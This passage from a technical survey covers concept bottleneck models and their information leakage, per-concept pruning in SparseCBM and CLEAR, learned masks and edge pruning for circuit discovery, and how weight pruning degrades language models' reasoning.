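Raising the precision from 11% to 35% lowered accuracy by less than two points, but raising it another 30 points lowered accuracy by almost 18. Lost leakage doesn't explain all of that drop, because at the highest threshold only two or three of the 312 attributes remain active for a typical image, too few to tell 200 species apart even if they are all correct.

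A learned selector did better than a fixed threshold. With concept scores from a network trained on human labels, it reached 77.5% accuracy and 53.8% precision. When CLIP's similarity scores replaced that network, accuracy was nearly the same, at 76.4%, but precision fell to 18.3%. Anyone comparing only the accuracies would think the two models equally good. (The selector itself may leak, because it chooses the concepts from the image and learns to do so from the class labels.)

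The label-free bottleneck had the most extreme result, with 74.1% accuracy and 0.06% precision. That precision is suspiciously low. The top row of the table, where nearly every concept is active, implies that about a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical image, so choosing concepts at random would give about 10% precision. A score more than 100 times lower suggests a mismatch between the method's outputs and the way the experiment scored them, not just leakage. Two other designs had precisions of 10.9% and 10.0%, about what random choice would give.

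Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts behind individual predictions and asked whether the model had probably classified the image correctly. The average answer for a model correlated strongly with its clarity (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but not with accuracy (−0.47, which could easily be chance). However, there were only eight models, in two groups with clarity scores around 0.56 and 0.25, so the high correlations mostly reflect that people trusted the models trained on human concept labels more than the other group.

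The food unit that encodes four and five stars as 0.85 and 0.95 leaks the rating despite having perfect precision. A badly trained food unit has low precision even if it carries no information about the rating. Panousis and Marcos therefore treat low precision only as a proxy for leakage.

### What carries over to text

All the experiments above use images, but the same mechanisms apply to a text classifier with a bottleneck because it has the same final layers. Some of the text results also serve as similar tests.

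In De Santis and colleagues' results on user requests, LICEM scored 64.4 points higher than the best classifier that used only the yes-or-no answers. By the same calculation as for clothing, at least that much of LICEM's accuracy came from outside the concept values, so the named concepts can explain little of it. On CEBaB the difference was about 5.6 points. Kalampalikis and colleagues wouldn't count this as leakage, because LICEM's text-dependent weights are a declared extra path for information.

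Tan and colleagues' corrections raised the accuracy of the restaurant models, whereas corrections lowered the accuracy of the leaky clothing model. This result is more encouraging, because it means the restaurant models must use their units at least partly as intended. They may still leak, since a correction both fixes a wrong concept and erases any other information in the unit's value, and the experiment measured only the net effect.

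Park's test would be more conclusive, and it needs only one extra training run per model. For CEBaB, the test would shuffle the concept labels across the 1,755 training reviews. If RoBERTa with a bottleneck still scored close to 70.98%, its 0.38-point loss in accuracy would not be evidence about the food, service, ambiance and noise concepts. For CB-LLM, the shuffle would have to come after the correction step, because that step writes the class labels into the concept targets.

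### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy, and few people would accept a much worse model for a purer explanation. On this view, leakage can be benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part of the representation contains what the text or image reveals about the label beyond the concepts. The second, localisation, is that the information about each named concept is in the component that a person changes when correcting that concept.

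The main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model has an explicit side channel of 500 unnamed units alongside the concepts. Its training includes an extra loss that penalises errors made when all the concepts are set to their true values. This model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts in the side-channel model improved its accuracy further.

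Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as between two training runs of the non-leaky model (4.45). Without the additional loss, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that leakage needn't make corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that the model reaches its predictions the way the non-leaky one does, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The 26-point gap between the models suggests that the unnamed units matter a great deal. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance on concepts more directly in models with a side channel, as the share of the total predictive contribution that comes from the concepts. They raise this share by randomly switching off the side channel during training. With the incomplete clothing concepts, their model scored 92.4% with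 a side channel and 57.1% without one, which shows how much the concepts leave out.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a linear classifier on true bottleneck units. The contributions of food, service, ambiance and noise add up to the score, so they explain the prediction completely, even when it is bad. They can't explain the diner's actual rating. The choice is between a complete account of a less accurate prediction and a partial account of a more accurate one. The second may well be more useful to someone who wants good predictions and the ability to correct them, but it doesn't support a claim that named concepts involve no loss of accuracy.

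Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later weakened the case that such leakage is safe. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), they prove that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This is because the unnamed units may have adapted to the model's mistakes. Suppose a restaurant model computes the rating as 1 + 2 × food + an unnamed unit. For a four-star review, it scores the food at 0.6 when the correct value is 1, and the unnamed unit compensates by adding 1.8, which brings the total to 4.0. Correcting only the food score raises the total to 4.8, so the model predicts five stars.

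Verghese and colleagues tested models that identify birds, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts. They corrected each model's concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. When the models were trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. This matters because a person checking a prediction will usually correct only a few concepts.

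The harm was frequent but small. At the worst point in an order of corrections, the task loss averaged 0.0054 above its starting value. In models without the additional loss, correcting all the concepts raised the task loss by 0.0198. Verghese and colleagues then added a second penalty, for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This reduced the average harm at the worst point to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

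## Pruning a classifier into one subnetwork per concept

In a standard concept bottleneck, every concept unit takes the same vector as input. The explanation shows how much the food score added to the rating, but not which of the network's weights produced that score. SparseCBM, which Tan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, prunes the transformer separately for each concept, so that each score comes from its own subnetwork. In their experiments, the bottleneck lowered accuracy and pruning lowered it hardly any further, but a later comparison found a larger loss.

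### From four masks to one label

SparseCBM starts from a trained transformer with a concept bottleneck and adds one mask per concept. To rate a restaurant review, it then takes these steps:

1. Apply the food mask to the transformer's weights and run the review through the subnetwork that remains.
2. Turn the resulting vector into a food score between 0 and 1.
3. Do the same for service, ambiance and noise, each with its own mask.
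4. Multiply each score by its weight in the final linear layer and add up the products.

As a formula,

label score = sum over concepts k of φₖ × σ(ψₖ · f(x; Mₖ ⊙ θ)).

Here θ is the transformer's weights, and Mₖ ⊙ θ is those weights multiplied by the mask of concept k. The masked transformer f turns the review x into a vector, ψₖ and σ turn that vector into a score, and φₖ is the score's weight in the final layer. The review worked by hand in the first section would still get 3.71 stars if its four scores stayed the same. The masks give the reader a list of the weights behind each score. Tan and colleagues also use gradients inside each subnetwork to find the words that most affected a concept.

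Each mask needs a loss of its own to guide the pruning, so Tan and colleagues split the joint loss by concept:

total loss = sum over concepts k of (label loss for k + γ × concept loss for k).

Because the label loss appears in every term, pruning for food keeps weights that help predict the rating as well as weights that detect opinions about food. A weight that responds to rude waiters could stay in the food mask because rude waiters lower ratings, and information about service could then leak into the food subnetwork.

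Splitting the loss also changes what the model learns. In ordinary joint training, the label loss depends on the sum of the concepts' contributions, so good food and bad service can combine to predict three stars. If taken literally, the split loss makes each concept predict the rating alone, so it penalises the food concept for predicting five stars for that review.

### Choosing the weights to remove

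A good mask removes the weights whose loss does the least harm. To estimate the harm, write θ* for the trained weights and Δθ for the change that pruning makes to them. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ* + Δθ) ≈ L(θ*) + Δθᵀ∇L + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

The gradient ∇L is the slope of the loss. Training stops near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero, so the middle term drops out:

loss change ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

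H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight, meaning how sharply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its trained value. The other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. Removing a weight w changes it by −w, which raises the loss by ½ × curvature × w².

Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a curvature of 0.2, and another is 0.1 with a curvature of 10. Removing the first raises the loss by ½ × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025, and removing the second raises it by ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. Removing the larger weight increases the loss less, but a rule that deletes the smallest weights first would remove the other one.

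Interactions between weights can change the result. If the Hessian entry for this pair is 1, removing both weights raises the loss by 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.125. If the entry is −1, the last term becomes −0.05 and the total increase is 0.025, so removing the second weight after the first does not raise the loss further.

Adjusting the remaining weights can also compensate for a removal. If the interaction between the two weights is 1, raising the second from 0.1 to 0.15 while removing the first halves the increase in loss, from 0.025 to 0.0125.

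BERT has over a hundred million weights, so its full Hessian would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. SparseCBM uses approximations from *The Optimal BERT Surgeon*, by Kurtic, Campos and colleagues (2022). They estimate the Hessian from the gradients of individual training examples (1,024 in their own experiments) and keep only 50-by-50 blocks along its diagonal. They then score groups of weights and remove the lowest-scoring groups, ignoring interactions between groups. They note that removing many weights in one step makes the Taylor approximation less accurate. Even so, they compressed BERT tenfold with an accuracy drop of less than 1%, which makes it plausible that a quarter of the weights is enough to detect one concept.

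They wanted a smaller, faster network, which needs only one mask. Adjusting the remaining weights is awkward when several masks share one network. If pruning for food raises a weight to 0.15 and pruning for service leaves it at 0.1, the two subnetworks have different values for that weight. Tan and colleagues include the adjustment in their appendix, but their prediction formula applies every mask to the same unadjusted weights.

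### The default pruning ratio and the overlap between masks

For K concepts, the default pruning ratio is at least 1 − 1/K, or 75% for the four concepts in CEBaB. Each subnetwork then keeps at most 1/K of the weights, so in principle no two subnetworks need to share a weight.

The pruning rule doesn't require the subnetworks to use separate weights. Each mask comes from its own loss, with no penalty for keeping a weight that another mask has kept. Weights that help with any English sentence, for example by linking an adjective to its noun, are likely to matter for all four concepts. Tan and colleagues found overlaps between the subnetworks and explain that they had not imposed strict separation.

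If each of the four masks kept a random quarter of the network's weights, any two would share a quarter of the weights they kept, and the four together would cover about 68% of the network. The 75% pruning ratio therefore applies to each concept separately, and the classifier as a whole may still use most of its weights across the four runs.

Tan and colleagues show the masks as heatmaps, which make it hard to judge how distinct the masks are. *Routing the Lottery* (2026), a study of separate subnetworks for different kinds of data, measures overlap as the number of weights two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. The result is 0 for masks with nothing in common and 1 for identical masks. It would be about 0.14 for two random masks that each keep a quarter of the weights. The study compares this overlap with accuracy to check for subnetwork collapse, its term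 for subnetworks performing worse when they overlap too much. The same calculation on the food and service masks would show how much of each mask belongs to its concept alone.

Even a fully separate mask would be hard to read. A quarter of BERT is still more than 20 million weights.

### Separating the cost of concepts from the cost of pruning

Tan and colleagues tested six underlying models in *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, and OPT is a family of text-generating models from Meta. The scores below are averages of three runs. "Dense" means a concept bottleneck without pruning. The accuracy loss from using concepts is the baseline's accuracy minus the dense bottleneck's, and the additional loss from pruning is the dense bottleneck's accuracy minus SparseCBM's.

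On CEBaB, with five possible ratings, the task accuracies are:

| Model | Baseline | Dense | SparseCBM | Cost of concepts | Added cost of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.3 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| BERT | 67.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| OPT-125M | 70.8 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| OPT-350M | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
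| OPT-1.3B | 74.7 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 51.3 | – | – | – | – |

On the film reviews of IMDB-C, where the test set has only 50 texts, they are:

| Model | Baseline | Dense | SparseCBM | Cost of concepts | Added cost of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.1 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| BERT | 78.3 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
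| OPT-125M | 84.3 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| OPT-350M | 86.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 88.4 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 71.4 | – | – | – | – |

Nearly all of the accuracy loss comes from the concept bottleneck, which lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.3 points on CEBaB and 1.6 on IMDB-C. Pruning lowered it further in only two comparisons. On average, pruning lowered accuracy by another 0.1 points on CEBaB and raised it by 0.3 on IMDB-C.

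DistilBERT loses 6.4 points on CEBaB, far more than the other models, which lose between 1.0 and 1.9. Its baseline is also surprisingly high, 2.4 points above that of BERT, the larger model it was trained to imitate. A baseline that is high by chance could explain some of the gap, but the dense DistilBERT is also three points less accurate than the dense BERT.

SparseCBM may have a slight advantage over the dense bottleneck. Its macro F1 is higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the exception is again OPT-350M on CEBaB. However, the individual differences are small for test sets of this size.

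This advantage could come from pruning, but it could also come from SparseCBM's longer training time, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Another possible reason is that SparseCBM computes a separate vector for each concept, while the dense model computes one for all of them. Training the dense bottleneck for as long would test the training-time explanation. Giving each concept a random mask before further training would help test whether it matters which weights are pruned.

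The concept accuracies follow a similar pattern:

| Model | CEBaB, dense | CEBaB, SparseCBM | IMDB-C, dense | IMDB-C, SparseCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.1 | 82.0 | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| BERT | 83.2 | 83.5 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| RoBERTa | 82.6 | 82.8 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| OPT-125M | 85.4 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| OPT-350M | 87.8 | 87.3 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.0 | 89.9 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.9 | – | 64.5 | – |

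Keeping only a quarter of the weights or fewer hardly affects how well the units match their labels. On CEBaB, the larger OPT models predict concepts better and lose less accuracy to the bottleneck. The same pattern appeared in the earlier experiments with GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa.

The GPT-4 row is of historical interest only, and Tan and colleagues doubted that the model's ratings depended on the concepts it listed.

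The dense bottlenecks predict the CEBaB concepts much less accurately in the pruning paper than in Tan and colleagues' first paper, and this difference is harder to explain. The pruning paper's default concept weight γ is 5, ten times the best value in the first paper, and a higher weight should improve concept prediction.

The 2025 comparison by Sun and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent replication. Their pruned RoBERTa model scored 2.5 points below their dense bottleneck on CEBaB, whereas in the original experiment the pruned model scored 0.2 points above the dense one. Either result could be partly chance. Together they suggest that pruning adds between zero and about 2.5 points to the accuracy loss from using concepts.

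### Higher pruning ratios

Tan and colleagues also varied the pruning ratio on CEBaB. The best-performing ratio was higher for larger models, and every model got worse when pruned too far. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models having more redundant weights. The curves are consistent with the theory, which allows accuracy to hold steady or improve at low ratios before it drops.

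The accuracy tables don't show the same advantage for larger models. On CEBaB, pruning raised the accuracy of DistilBERT, the smallest model, by 0.8 points and lowered that of OPT-350M, the second largest, by 1.7. If all the rows use the default ratio, these differences are probably due more to variation between training runs than to model size.

A pruning ratio that preserves accuracy may still blur the concepts. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) examined an image classifier at several pruning ratios, using concepts extracted from the network afterwards. Without pruning, the main concept behind "parachute" was a brightly coloured canopy against a clear blue sky. At 30% pruning, it mixed yellow canopies with red-and-white patterns. At 70%, a single dominant concept combined suspension lines, stripes and canopies. This example covers only one class of images,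 and the network was not trained to match concept labels, so the result may not carry over to SparseCBM, but it is a reason not to assume that a sparser network is always easier to understand.

### Whether a mask isolates its concept

A subnetwork's accuracy at predicting food doesn't show that the unpruned model used the same weights for food. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that subnetworks found with learned masks are unlikely to reflect how a model really computes. If the weights outside a mask don't matter, restoring some of them to part of their original strength should change nothing. A mask learned only with those weights fully removed will probably fail this test when someone chooses the partial restoration that does the most damage.

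The criticism concerns methods that train masks directly, whereas SparseCBM computes its masks from importance scores. Tan and colleagues also removed the weights completely and didn't try restoring them partially. A simpler check would be to predict service with the food mask. If it worked as well as the service mask, the food mask would not be very specific to food.

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers made masks for Llama-3-8B that produce different personality types, such as the Myers-Briggs type INFP. They restored the weights that the INFP mask had removed, one group of modules at a time. Restoring most attention layers changed little, but restoring certain MLP modules pushed the model's answers strongly towards another type, ENFJ. The experiment links the behaviour to particular parts of the network, which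 a heatmap of a mask can't do.

The masks lowered scores on two general tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, by at most 1.6%. But the baseline on one of them was only 37.8%, and guessing on its four-option questions gives 25%, so that score had limited room to fall.

### Editing a mask after a mistake

Masks also allow a new kind of intervention. Setting a wrong food score to its correct value fixes one prediction, but the model will make the same mistake if it sees the review again. Tan and colleagues instead change the mask of the concept that the model got wrong:

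1. Compute the gradient for that concept's subnetwork on the misread review.
2. Score every weight by the absolute size of its gradient times its value.
3. Switch off the lowest-scoring active weights, up to 1% of the whole network, and switch on the same number of the highest-scoring inactive ones.
4. Adjust the mask further with the joint loss, while the weights themselves stay frozen.

The pruning ratio stays the same because each edit removes as many weights as it restores. DistilBERT has about 66 million weights, so one edit switches off about 660,000 and switches on as many others. The score in step 2 does not show whether a weight would raise or lower the loss, so some of the restored weights could make the prediction worse, and step 4 has to correct for this.

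On CEBaB, these edits improved DistilBERT's concept and rating predictions, and a 1% share worked better than the others Tan and colleagues tried. They compare the results with those of plain DistilBERT models trained separately on the concepts or the ratings. They call the plain models' results a theoretical upper bound, but the edited model could exceed it because it learns from the test reviews and the plain models don't. Before the edits, SparseCBM's rating accuracy was 5.6 points below the plain model's, so it had plenty of room to improve.

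The procedure needs the correct concept labels to identify wrong predictions, and the label loss in step 4's joint loss needs the correct rating. DistilBERT's 82% concept accuracy implies about 1,200 wrong concept predictions across the test set, and correcting each one could fit the masks to the same reviews used to measure their accuracy. Tan and colleagues reject fine-tuning on test data because it risks overfitting, and the same objection applies to their masks, even if each edit affects only 2% of the weights.

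The comparison with a model that has seen no test labels is therefore unfair, and the gain shouldn't count as a reduction in the accuracy loss. It could still show that the model learns from corrections, which would be useful in practice. A fair test would use some reviews to edit the masks and others to measure accuracy, keeping all rewrites of a review in the same group. It would also give the plain classifier the same corrections through ordinary fine-tuning.

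In a follow-up study, *Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned plain BERT on examples that people had identified as mispredicted. Macro F1 rose from 79.75 to 81.23 on the CEBaB test set but fell from 80.03 to 76.43 on the development set, so the loss was visible only on the second set of reviews.

### Correcting mistakes without test labels

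The same follow-up presents CLEAR, a successor to SparseCBM that doesn't need correct labels at test time. It replaces the masks with experts, which are parallel MLP modules inside a transformer layer. For each concept, a small router chooses a few experts to run. CLEAR runs more experts for a concept when both the router's choice and the concept score are unusually uncertain. To prepare the model for this, the second half of training gradually increases the number of experts.

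Tan and colleagues compared this with an "oracle" version that uses the correct labels to find the mistakes. These are the macro F1 scores on CEBaB with T5, a language model from Google:

| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain T5 | 82.65 |
| Dense bottleneck | 80.63 |
| CLEAR, no correction | 81.30 |
| CLEAR, all experts for every review | 78.81 |
| CLEAR, corrects doubtful predictions | 81.80 |
| CLEAR, corrects known mistakes (oracle) | 82.06 |

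Correcting doubtful predictions adds 0.5 points, about two thirds of the 0.76 points the oracle adds. However, the same paper's main results table lists the corrected model at 82.14, which would put it above the oracle. Running every expert on every review lowers the score by 2.5 points, so the gain doesn't come simply from using more of the network.

On the CEBaB ratings, plain T5 has a higher macro F1 than every version of CLEAR, including the one given information about which predictions are wrong. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' claim that CLEAR outperforms all the baselines, before and after correction.

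## Cutting a trained language model down to one task

SparseCBM uses a formula to choose which weights to remove. Researchers can also freeze a trained model and use gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps only the parts sufficient for one task. On a logic task, one such method kept less than 0.04% of a 13-billion-parameter model's connections and stayed within three points of the full model's accuracy. This result is weak evidence of how much of a model researchers can remove without damaging its other abilities.

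### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Every weight gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. (A gate can also control a whole unit or a connection between two modules.) Training leaves the weights as they are and adjusts only the gates, and sometimes a small output layer, to minimise

total loss = task loss + λ × expected share of gates that are open.

The constant λ sets how much each open gate adds to the total loss. With 1,000 gates and λ = 1, each open gate adds 0.001, so closing one lowers the total loss if the task loss rises by less than that.

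Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in each gate, but a switch that is either on or off gives no such information. The usual solution is to train a smooth substitute for the switch. Each gate has an adjustable number θ, and its value at each training step comes from a random draw:

1. Draw u between 0 and 1, and compute s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ) / β), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant.
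2. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Take u = 0.5 and β = 1. If θ is 3, s is 0.95, which stretches to 1.04, so the gate is fully open. If θ is −3, the gate is fully closed. If θ is 1, the gate is at 0.78, and a small change in θ moves it, so gradient descent can adjust θ. Because u is random, even a gate that has nearly settled sometimes lands between 0 and 1 and can still change. The penalty uses the probability that a gate is above zero, which is also a smooth function of θ. After training, each gate becomes 0 or 1.

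### Subnetwork probing

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used this method to test what grammatical information BERT encodes before fine-tuning. They searched for a subnetwork of BERT that already predicts grammar, setting the masked weights to zero and training only the gates and an output layer. The standard approach was to train a probe to predict grammar from BERT's internal vectors, but a probe with enough capacity can learn the task by itself, so its accuracy may be weak evidence about BERT.

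They tested part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on) and named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations). The main experiments used one gate per neuron. As a control, they repeated the search on a BERT with its layers reset to random weights.

| Task | Fine-tuned BERT | Masked BERT | Accuracy cost | Masked BERT with random layers |
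|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 95.69 | 93.39 | 2.30 | 87.53 |
| Dependency parsing | 89.93 | 86.86 | 3.07 | 54.31 |
| Named entity recognition | 93.68 | 87.94 | 5.74 | 68.09 |

Masking scores 2 to 6 points lower than fine-tuning all the weights. The last column shows that choosing a mask is itself a way of learning. A masked network with random layers tags 87.5% of words correctly, partly because it keeps BERT's word vectors and many words have only one likely part of speech. High accuracy after masking is therefore weak evidence that the original model had the ability. The evidence is much stronger for parsing, where pretrained layers add 33 points.

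The masks also show where BERT handles each task. Cao and colleagues pruned as many weights as they could while staying within 10% of the fine-tuned accuracy. The surviving weights for part-of-speech tagging were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were higher, and those for recognizing names were higher still. In the network with random layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

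### Gates on connections

A neuron or a weight can serve many purposes, so a list of surviving ones is hard to interpret. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on connections between modules instead. Edge Pruning splits the running vector that each module reads into the outputs of the earlier modules, and gives each output a gate:

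input to a module = sum over earlier modules of [gate × output + (1 − gate) × output on an altered prompt].

The altered prompt is the original with a small edit that should change the answer. A closed gate delivers the earlier module's output for the altered prompt instead of zero.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on GPT-2 with tasks such as completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". They used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions of the circuit, meaning the connections left after pruning, differed from the full model's. Identical predictions score zero, and choosing randomly between the two names scores 0.69. With 96.6% of connections removed, Edge Pruning scored 0.25. An earlier method that tests connections one at a time scored 0.92, and a faster one that estimates their importance from gradients scored 3.47. Edge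 Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had built from known programs.

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B and Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that contain an instruction and another for few-shot prompts, which contain three solved examples. The full model has 3,872,820 connections.

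| | Connections | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |

The circuits lose 2.75 and 2 points on the prompts used to find them, with more than 99.96% of connections removed. The full model is not fine-tuned on the task, so the losses might be larger against a fine-tuned baseline. The percentages are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests the test used 400 examples. If so, both losses are within the sampling margin of about three points.

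But the circuits differ from the full model more than these losses suggest. The instruction circuit gives the same answer as the full model on only 90% of examples. If both always answer "True" or "False", the circuit is wrong and the model right on about 6.4% of examples, and the reverse is true on about 3.6%. Both kinds of disagreement are errors for someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour, but they partly cancel out in the accuracy score.

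The pruning ratio covers only connections between modules, because Edge Pruning leaves each module's internal weights intact. The circuit also can't run by itself as a small model, because the full model has to compute values on the altered prompt to replace the removed connections. Bhaskar and colleagues say that even a circuit this sparse is hard to interpret, and they analysed only a small region of it by hand.

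### What replaces a removed part

How accurate a circuit seems depends on what replaces the outputs of the parts outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes several options, including zero, each part's average output over many prompts, and its output on a different prompt.

Suppose a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" by computing

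score = A + B − 4,

where a positive score means "Mary" and a negative one means "John". Module A tracks who is giving the flowers. It outputs 3 here and −3 when Mary is the giver, so its average is 0. Module B signals that a name should come next and outputs 4 on every such prompt. The full model's score is 3 + 4 − 4 = 3, which is correct. These are the scores when one module is removed:

| Removed module | Replaced by zero | Replaced by its average | Replaced by its output when Mary gives |
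|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 3 |

B looks essential with zeros, because removing it changes the answer to "John", but it looks irrelevant with either of the other rules, and a search using one of them would leave it out of the circuit. Removing A leaves the model undecided under the first two rules and makes it confidently wrong under the third.

As Miller and colleagues explain, replacing a part's output with an average or a value from another prompt deletes only the information that varies between prompts and keeps whatever they share. This helps to isolate a narrow task from general grammar, but it also leaves the circuit less to compute. The Boolean circuits, for example, don't have to establish that the answer should be "True" or "False", because the altered prompt also calls for one of those answers. Setting the output to zero tests whether the model can do without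 the part, but it can also put the network in states that never occurred in training, so a drop in accuracy may exaggerate the part's importance.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. The choice of rule doesn't always matter. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), a study of string-editing tasks, replacing the removed parts with zeros or with averages gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapted subnetwork probing to use values from altered prompts instead of zeros, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Cao and colleagues. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, reports results under several rules.

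### Pruning without giving up other abilities

Engineers who prune a model to make it cheaper to run want it to keep all its abilities, and they set the removed weights to zero. Under these conditions, they can remove a far smaller share of the weights. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) was the first to prune models with more than 100 billion weights accurately without retraining. It prunes one layer at a time, using a second-order rule to choose which weights to remove, then adjusts the others so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.

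Pruning half the weights of OPT-175B, the largest OPT model, lowered its perplexity from 8.35 to 8.21 and raised its average accuracy on five tests from 70.3% to 70.5%. When the weights to remove were instead chosen only for being the smallest, accuracy fell to 31.1%. Pruning did more harm to smaller models, raising the perplexity of the 125-million-weight version from 27.7 to 36.9. These results suggested that large models could be pruned by half with little harm, but none of the tests required a long chain of reasoning.

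Newer experiments show that reasoning can fail while perplexity still looks acceptable. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gradually removed weights from Qwen3-8B-Base while continuing to train the rest on general text. They measured perplexity, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that the model solves step by step.

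| Pruning ratio | Perplexity | Multiple choice | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.93 | 65.09 | 87.64 |
| 70% | 9.00 | 57.83 | 28.05 |
| 90% | 13.49 | 44.79 | 2.35 |
| 95% | 16.08 | 41.58 | 2.88 |
| 99% | 23.39 | 38.99 | 2.12 |

At 70% pruning, the model loses 7 points on multiple choice and almost 60 on maths. Guessing would score about 36% on the multiple-choice tests, so the model pruned by 99% has lost nearly all its accuracy above chance there too. Its perplexity is still lower than that of the unpruned 125-million-weight OPT model.

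In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate after that, and works 45 hours. The original model adds $400 and 5 × $12 to get $460. The 70% model works out the overtime rate correctly but adds it only once, for a total of $412. The 95% model repeats pieces of the question. A single mistake like the 70% model's makes the answer wrong but barely affects perplexity, which averages over every token. If each problem took eight independent steps, a drop in per-step reliability from 98.4% to 85.3% would explain the whole fall in accuracy from 88% to 28%. Training on maths problems after pruning might recover some of the loss, but Jang and colleagues didn't try it.

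Perplexity can rank two pruning methods in the opposite order from their performance on reasoning tasks. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), two methods each removed half the weights of a Mistral model. The method with the worse perplexity (10.5 against 9.8) did better on every reasoning task.

Models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer have another problem, which is that pruning can stop them from finishing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, tested a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model on hard maths problems that the unpruned version had solved. With half the weights removed, it still solved 91.7% of them. With 60% removed, it solved 77.8%. The share of wrong final answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, while the share of attempts that never ended rose from 3.8% to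 16.8%. About 41% of the unfinished attempts at 60% already contained the right answer, typically in the first seventh of the text. (Because the models choose their words partly at random, rerunning the unpruned model would probably lose some of these problems as well.)

How much of a model can be pruned without a large loss of accuracy also depends on the sample text used for pruning. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) removed half the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The pruned model's maths accuracy was 35.6% when the sample was general web text, 49.6% when it was maths questions, and 66.4% when it also included the model's own solutions. Pruning on maths solutions partly specialises the model for maths, so a good maths score doesn't guarantee that its other abilities survived. *OBC-Prune* (2026), a later method of the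 same kind, kept about 46% accuracy on a 7-billion-weight model with 70% of the weights removed, where competing methods were near collapse, but it also collapsed at 80%.

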